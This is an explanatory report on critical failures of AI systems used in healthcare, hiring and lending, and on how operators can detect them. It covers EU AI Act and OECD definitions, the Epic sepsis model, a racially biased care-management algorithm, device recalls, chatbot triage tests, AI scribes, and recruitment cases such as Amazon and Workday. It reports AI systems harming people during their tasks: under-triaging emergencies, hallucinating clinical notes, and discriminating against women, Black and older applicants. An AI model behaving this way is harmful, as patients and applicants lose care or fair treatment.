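# Critical AI failures in healthcare, recruitment and credit, and how operators can detect them

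## What counts as a critical AI failure?

Hospitals, employers and lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who needs urgent treatment, who gets a job interview and who can borrow money. Each system takes in data about a person, such as a patient's blood results, and produces a prediction, recommendation or decision. The intended output is what the system should produce for a given case, according to its stated purpose and documented performance. The deviation is the measured gap between the actual and the intended output. A failure is critical when the deviation causes, or could plausibly cause, serious harm to health or a serious violation of rights.

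An AI system usually involves two organisations. The provider develops it and places it on the market, and the operator uses it in its own work or decisions. A hospital that buys an alert system from a software company is an operator. In *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the organisation that uses the system is called the "deployer", and "operator" also covers providers, importers and distributors. The Act places special requirements on high-risk uses, meaning those that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among them.

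### Three examples

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and a patient's chances depend heavily on early treatment. A sepsis alert repeatedly calculates a risk score from pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. It is meant to fire for every patient who is developing sepsis, early enough to help, and for no one else. If it fails to fire, the patient may get antibiotics hours late and may die. If it fires for a patient without sepsis, that patient may go through needless tests and treatment. Staff who receive many false alerts also start to dismiss them, which puts patients who do have sepsis at risk.

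An employer with, say, 2,000 applications for 20 posts might use a CV-screening tool to score each application against the job's requirements and pass the highest-scoring few hundred to a recruiter. The tool should rank applicants by their ability to do the work. It makes an error when it puts a qualified applicant below the cut, perhaps because it learned from past decisions in which managers preferred men. The applicant loses the chance of a job and receives the same standard rejection as other rejected applicants.

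A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. The lender refuses applicants below a cut-off or charges them more interest. When the score is too low, someone who would have repaid is refused the loan or overpays for it, and can also have trouble getting housing, electricity or a phone contract. When it is too high, the lender loses money and the borrower ends up with a debt they cannot repay.

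### The basic accuracy terms

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients in a month, of whom 50 develop sepsis, and the alert performs as follows.

| | Patients with sepsis (50) | Patients without sepsis (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 true positives | 95 false positives |
| No alert | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

A false positive is an alert for a patient who doesn't have the condition, and a false negative is a case the system misses. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Even at these rates, only 40 of the 135 alerts, about 30%, are for patients with sepsis, because patients without it are so much more numerous. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason: the system is right about 895 of 1,000 patients, while one that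 never raised an alert would be right about 950.

The threshold sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Lowering it might raise sensitivity to 90% and cut specificity to 80%. Alerts would then go to five more patients with sepsis and 95 more without it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many false alarms the ward can handle, which the hospital can judge better than the software company.

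Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative depends on what the system is designed to identify. Refusing a reliable borrower is a false positive if the credit model is designed to identify people who will default, but a false negative if it is designed to identify people who will repay. An operator comparing two products has to check which outcome each provider counted as positive.

Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. A credit score is well calibrated if, among 200 borrowers each given a 5% risk of default, about 10 default. If 20 default, the score understates the risk by half, even if it still ranks borrowers in the right order. A score can also look calibrated overall but be wrong for every group. If the 200 borrowers come equally from two neighbourhoods, and 2 default in the first and 8 in the second, the overall rate is still 5%.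 Borrowers in the first neighbourhood then pay interest based on a 5% risk, although only 2% of them default.

### Deviation and harm

The harm an error does is not always proportional to its size. An alert system might give a 5% risk of sepsis to a patient whose true risk is 90%, but do no harm because doctors have already diagnosed sepsis and begun treatment. A software update might lower every credit score by five points on a scale of several hundred, so that no single score looks odd. But if the lender handles 200,000 applications a year, and 2% of applicants score less than five points above the cut-off, 4,000 people a year will be refused a loan that they would have been given before the update.

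Smaller incidents can also accumulate into a serious one. For this reason, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes a "series of events" in its definition of a serious incident. An operator therefore has to assess both how far the outputs deviate and how severe the failure is. Severity means how grave the consequences are for the people concerned, not how often the failure happens.

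Safety-relevant harm is harm to health, such as death, injury or a longer hospital stay. Perset and Aranda also include psychological harm. Rights-relevant harm is the loss of something the law entitles a person to, which in recruitment and lending is mainly equal treatment. One system can cause both kinds. For example, a sepsis alert that catches 85% of cases in men and 65% in women leaves more women untreated and also gives them a worse service than men.

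### Incident, malfunction, hazard and serious incident

The OECD classifies AI events by whether harm has occurred. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, human rights, legally protected entitlements, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, such as a near miss, is an AI hazard. Each term has a "serious" version for death, serious harm to health, serious violations of rights and comparable damage. A critical failure can therefore be either a serious incident or a serious hazard. According to *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article on the definitions, experts and policymakers deliberated over them for more than 18 months. They left each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and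 hazards to address.

The AI Act is narrower, since its central term requires that the harm has happened. Under point 49 of *Article 3*, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
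- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of this definition's vague terms. The European Commission has tried to address this with draft guidance, which it published on 26 September 2025 and opened for comment until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice.

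*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines an incident as an unplanned deviation in the characteristics of performance. It defines a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a failure to uphold the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. Operators can therefore use the stated performance as a benchmark. If the documented sensitivity is 80% and a hospital finds 60% among its own patients, the system is malfunctioning, even if no one can explain why. The Commission does not strictly separate the two terms and gives one set of examples for both: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

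Misclassifications are on that list, but they can occur even when a system works exactly as the provider promised. A system with a documented sensitivity of 80% will miss ten of every fifty patients who have the condition. If one of those ten dies because treatment came too late, that is a serious incident on a plain reading of the draft, because a misclassification led to a death and the text doesn't require the error rate to be worse than documented. An operator that looks only for drops below the documented figures would overlook such a case.

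The draft also accepts indirect causation. A failure counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, even when a human decision came in between. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision based on that analysis, and the patient is harmed. In another, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In the credit example, a score incorrectly marks a person as unreliable, and the lender then denies the loan. In the recruitment example, a system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applications. A hospital or bank therefore cannot exclude a failure merely because a member of staff signed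 the decision.

The draft does not count harm from wrong and unexpected use by the people working with the system, but it does count harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It is debatable whether the exclusion applies when a nurse ignores a correct alert after forty false ones, because that mistake is hardly unexpected.

The Commission reads the Act narrowly on rights, saying that only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods. This seems to conflict with the credit example on causation, which concerns one person's loan refusal. The most likely way to reconcile them is that a single refusal counts as harm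 the system caused, but becomes a serious incident only as part of a wider pattern. The table applies both sets of definitions to the running examples.

| Event | Perset and Aranda | *Article 3* read with *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* |
|---|---|---|
| The alert misses a patient with sepsis; a nurse notices in time | Serious hazard (near miss) | Incident or malfunction, not a serious incident |
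| The alert misses a patient, who dies for lack of early treatment | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| The CV tool excludes women across thousands of applications | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| The credit score wrongly costs one applicant a loan | Incident, if the refusal causes financial harm | Probably not a serious incident unless others suffer the same |

The classification does not determine who must report what. For example, if the AI is itself a medical device, the AI Act's own reporting duty covers only infringements of fundamental rights.

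### What the provider knows and what the operator sees

The provider knows how it built the model, which data it used and how the system scored in tests. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text consolidated in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to share much of this in its instructions for use, including the intended purpose, the expected level of accuracy with the metrics behind it, and any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The provider must include performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". This qualification matters to employers and lenders choosing a system, because average figures can hide discrimination that group figures show. *Article 13* takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical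 devices. Before December 2027, the buyer of a CV tool may have to secure these figures by contract.

The operator sees how the system performs on its own cases. A provider may have tested its sepsis alert on general wards, while the hospital uses it for cancer patients whose blood values are already abnormal. Nurses may find that the alert tends to arrive after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, when it is correct but too late to help. The provider's test results would show neither problem. In *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer*, the EU's legislators reason that deployers can identify risks nobody foresaw during development because they know the context of use and the people affected. *Recital 91*, another passage from the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the need to monitor performance in a real-life setting as one reason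 for deployers to have duties of their own. In *Deployer obligations*, a summary by the Austrian regulator RTR, the most basic of these duties is to take the technical and organisational measures needed to use the system according to the provider's instructions.

### Silent failure

A silent failure produces no error message and leaves the system apparently working, so it is harder to notice than a crash. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert expects lactate, a blood value that rises in severe sepsis, in milligrams per decilitre, and the laboratory switches to millimoles per litre. A dangerous result of 36 now arrives as 4, which the software interprets in the old unit as a reassuring level. Risk scores fall, fewer alerts go out, and the ward may seem to have fewer severe cases that month. A missed alert leaves nothing on the screen for staff to question, and when a patient deteriorates, they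 may well attribute it to the illness.

Slower changes are even harder to spot. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, that can make the system less accurate. For example, a credit model built when interest rates were low may keep producing scores in the usual range after rates rise, even though the same income and debts now mean a different risk of default.

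In recruitment and lending, rejected applicants cannot easily report discrimination, because each sees only their own rejection and the discrimination is visible only across many. The European Commission adds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it may be difficult to assess whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring.

The operator may also lack the ground truth needed to check an output. Ground truth is later or independent evidence of what the right output was, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a repaid loan. Hospitals often get it eventually, though early treatment can prevent the illness an alert predicted, which makes it harder to tell whether the alert was right. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. A lender learns which of its borrowers defaulted, but its own records show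 almost nothing about which of the people it refused would have repaid.

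## How have AI systems failed in healthcare, and who noticed?

The two best-known failures of AI in healthcare were a sepsis alert and a tool for choosing patients for extra care. Both had been in use for years before academic researchers uncovered their faults by comparing their output with patients' hospital records. Newer evidence of failures comes from recalls, injury reports, lawsuits, and tests of the language models that now advise patients and draft doctors' notes.

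### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to give early warning of sepsis. The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the sepsis model against their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded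 only to the first alert for each.

Doctors were already finding many of the same patients. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

The Michigan team measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet. AUC, the usual summary measure, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

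Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise and when, but the patients who most need an alert are those whom clinicians overlook. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

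Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should precede real use. It also said that they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The threshold argument is weak because the AUC covers all thresholds, so the choice of one cannot explain a result of 0.63. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at this one. Epic's point about local conditions is stronger. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests of the model, so some hospitals did get the performance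 stated on the information sheet, while at least one got a model worse than chance. Singh also accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

The Michigan study counted missed alerts but did not measure injuries. Many of the patients the model missed received prompt treatment anyway, and nobody has established how many were harmed because staff relied on it.

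Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patient data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the earlier model's share. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

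These results also leave out some of the sickest arrivals. The new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, and the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A model that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches about 42% of the total.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, analysed 198,494 encounters and found an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only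 predictions made before a clinician first ordered a lactate test. Part of the model's apparent predictive performance therefore still came from scores produced after somebody had begun to suspect sepsis.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version.

### A tool that predicted costs instead of illness

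Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so an algorithm ranks patients and is meant to identify those with the greatest health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

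The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

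The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it accurately predicted patients' medical costs for the next year, as its developers intended. Its scores were fair to Black and White patients by the test of calibration. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The error was using cost as a measure of illness. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. Even an accurate forecast of spending therefore makes Black patients appear to need less care than equally sick White patients.

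To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

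| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but only modestly changed how much cost or illness that group accounted for. An operator comparing the three models on overall accuracy could easily have judged them interchangeable.

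A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail. A hospital that compared this product only with its stated performance, one of the benchmarks in the European Commission's draft guidance, would have found no deviation. The rest of the industry missed the problem too. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Comparing the scores with the hospital's existing records of diagnoses and laboratory results exposed the problem.

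Doctors corrected little of the racial bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if the sickest of them had been selected.

The manufacturer learned of the results only after the researchers had finished. It repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. By then the product had affected millions of people. The study measured unequal access to help, not deaths or complications, but unequal treatment by race is itself a rights-relevant harm.

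### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Researchers could examine these two systems in depth because they had the underlying records. For most medical devices that use AI, the public evidence consists of recall records and incident reports held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A recall may involve removing a product from use, repairing it or correcting its software.

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but usually does not have to test it on patients. Three studies matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices to its recall records: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*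 (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Their samples overlap heavily.

| Study | Devices | Devices with a recall | Timing or number of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 recalls |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance |
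| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | median of 458 days from approval to recall |

In Lee and colleagues' study, 43% of AI device recalls happened early, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. This compares the timing of recalls, but news reports have presented it as showing that AI devices are recalled twice as often. Early recalls suggest that manufacturers are finding faults in hospitals that they could have found in testing. In November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

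Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, but the AI did not necessarily cause them. AI-enabled devices can also have ordinary hardware faults, and the recalls that Lin and colleagues list include a weak battery and lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head. Others are closer to the software failures that concern an operator, such as images that might appear flipped, wrongly calculated radiation doses, and a display that could bring up a different patient during a comparison of scans. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone.

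It is less clear whether better testing prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues calculated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, however, the rate for devices whose documents lacked this information was 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The uncertainty range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, so there may be no difference.

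Ren and colleagues also found that problems with how staff used a device were among the strongest warning signs. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of these problems (39%), compared with 3.6% of the others. Hospital staff are well placed to see these problems first.

### Reported injuries during surgery

Unlike recalls, which concern products, injury reports concern patients, but they establish less about the cause than recalls do. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for 36 of the 691 devices they studied: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

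The most serious recent allegations involve the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its distributor, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury from the device's roughly three years on the market without AI. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients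 had strokes after damage to a major artery.

The injuries were reported in real patients, unlike the errors in a simulated test, but nobody has proven that the AI contributed to them. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that it did. One suit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the AI contributed, because more operations or more diligent reporting would also have raised the count, and nobody has published the number of operations in each period.

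Incident reports can also make a device look worse than it is. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other cases to data display problems or user confusion, and said no patient was harmed. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled parts of the fetus. The report mentioned no injury, and the manufacturer's parent company said it did not indicate a safety issue.

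Reuters linked at least 1,401 FDA reports between 2021 and October 2025 to AI-enabled devices, but only 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true number of AI-related events could be higher or lower, because people filing reports often cannot tell whether the AI, another component or the user was at fault.

### Language models that advise patients

Language models create a different kind of risk because anyone can ask one whether a symptom needs urgent care. This triage advice should match the urgency of the case. Under-triage, or advising someone to wait when the case is urgent, can be fatal. Over-triage sends people to emergency departments unnecessarily.

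OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and it soon had millions of users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and compared the 960 answers with the urgency levels that three physicians had assigned. The system under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It handled textbook emergencies such as stroke correctly, but recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and for approaching respiratory failure. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the system also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases.

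In variations where relatives or friends played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases were almost 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Messages directing people to crisis support appeared more often when a suicidal patient had described no specific method than when they had described one, even though describing a method suggests a higher risk.

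The 52% measures errors in simulated cases, without real patients, and does not apply to emergencies in general. The 960 answers came from only 60 cases, some of which the researchers chose because they were hard, and a real user might ask follow-up questions or call an ambulance anyway. The test was still a useful warning because it took place within weeks of the launch rather than years later.

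Other models did better on another test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on simulated respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. For the high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The two tests used different cases and scoring, so the results cannot show that any of these chatbots is safer than ChatGPT Health.

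Field evidence is more reassuring, though thin. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review not limited to language models, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate may have counted only potentially harmful errors as under-triage. In the study with the highest rate, researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found that none had compromised patient safety. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. Such events are hard to detect, however, because a person who wrongly stays at home may never appear in the operator's records.

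### AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a summary for the patient's record. The draft should give a complete and accurate account of what the patient reported and the clinician decided. But it can omit something important or contain a hallucination, a statement with no basis in the conversation. Either error could affect later treatment, because other clinicians rely on the record.

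The largest evaluation cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* is by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and considered 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect diagnosis or management. At these rates, a clinic using AI to draft 30-sentence notes could expect about one significant hallucination for every five notes if nobody corrected the drafts.

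An AI scribe that rarely makes errors can still make serious ones. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test of a scribe that used video and sound to record simulated medication histories. It recorded 46 of 2,160 items incorrectly, or 2%. Most of the errors in patient details were wrong dates of birth, but in one case the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. It also replaced one drug in a combination product with another.

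In clinics, the clinician who signs the note usually finds the error. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes several examples from a cardiology clinic. The clinic's AI scribe, working in Dutch, turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. These mistakes are easy to spot. A more dangerous draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. The sentence was plausible, but the advice was outside a cardiologist's remit. The clinic also reported spending about 30% less time on documentation per visit, which is the reason to accept the extra checking.

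The number of errors that clinicians miss is much harder to establish. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7%), rating each error by the harm it could do if uncorrected. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group that relied on its clinicians to audit random notes of their own. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone checked every note before submission. Self-audit is weakest at catching omissions, because the clinician has to remember what is missing from a text that reads well. The same study describes omissions as the most common type of error elsewhere.

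### A deployment with better outcomes

These figures do not show how often AI fails in healthcare, because researchers and reporters look into systems they suspect of failing, and few hospitals publish results for tools that work. Even in sepsis prediction, Wong, Currey and colleagues name models with generally better accuracy than Epic's second version, including COMPOSER, which was developed at the University of California San Diego.

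*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina and colleagues, 2024) compared patients before and after two of the university's emergency departments began to use COMPOSER. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, the deployment was associated with a fall of 1.9 percentage points in hospital deaths, a relative reduction of 17%. The share of patients who received all the recommended early treatments rose by five percentage points, which could plausibly explain the fall in deaths. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in care over the same period may account for part of the improvement. But unlike the Epic validations, it measured whether patients survived.

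## How have recruitment systems failed, and who noticed?

Employers have no records on rejected applicants comparable to the medical records that exposed the failures in healthcare. Recruitment failures have instead come to light when a company tested its own tool, when an applicant applied twice, and when rejected applicants went to court. Researchers have also given AI models CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, but the results often conflict.

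### Where software acts in hiring

The AI Act's high-risk category covers software that places targeted job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Advert targeting can exclude people before they apply, and people who never see an advert don't know that they missed a job. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran job adverts on Facebook with identical targeting and found that the platform showed them to very different audiences. At the extremes, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

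Application forms often contain knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has a work permit or a particular licence. A fixed rule automatically rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer, with no AI involved.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes CV-ranking software that extracts information from the CV and the job description, converts both into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. Some systems use a language model to produce the score instead. Recruiters then choose from a ranked shortlist. Extraction is still difficult because CV layouts vary so much. If the software misses a job listed in a side column, a well-qualified applicant looks inexperienced and drops down the ranking. Some employers also use software to score online tests, personality questionnaires or recorded video interviews.

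An applicant can fail at any of these points without learning which one, or whether a recruiter read the application. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys that found more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, yet few applicants have sued. Experts think this is partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI.

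### Amazon's abandoned CV tool

In 2014 Amazon began building a tool that gave job applicants one to five stars. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described its failure in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), citing five people familiar with the project. The developers had trained the tool on CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 they had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

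Amazon's engineers neutralised the terms they had found, but could not guarantee that other words would not have the same effect. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The mistake resembles that of the care-management algorithm that used medical costs as a measure of illness. Amazon used past applicants as its guide to ability, and so reproduced the make-up of a male-dominated industry.

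Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Nobody has publicly identified an applicant who lost a job because of the tool. Unusually, the company found the fault itself. It was both provider and operator, so its engineers could examine which words raised or lowered a score, which an employer that buys a CV tool can seldom do.

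### An age limit exposed by a second application

In 2020 iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online, immediately rejected a woman's application. About a day later she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. HR Dive took this account from a complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 people in all. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle the case.

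The law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described only a form that asked for dates of birth and software that rejected applicants above the age limits, though many news reports called this an AI case. Because the software applied a fixed rule, one applicant could expose it by changing a single field. A model that learned from data might instead infer age from graduation years or length of experience and give older applicants slightly lower scores, which two applications from one person would probably not reveal.

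The company could have found the rule by reading its software settings or, before launch, by making the same comparison the applicant later made. According to JD Supra, the alleged rejections ran only from late March to early April 2020. A quarterly check of hiring figures could have come too late to help any of the 200 people.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 without getting one, and alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

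Mobley submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, which suggests nobody had read it. He also applied for a job whose requirements allegedly matched those of the contract job he was already doing at the same company. His CV showed he had graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his age and race. He also alleges that the personality tests some employers required put people with depression and anxiety at a disadvantage.

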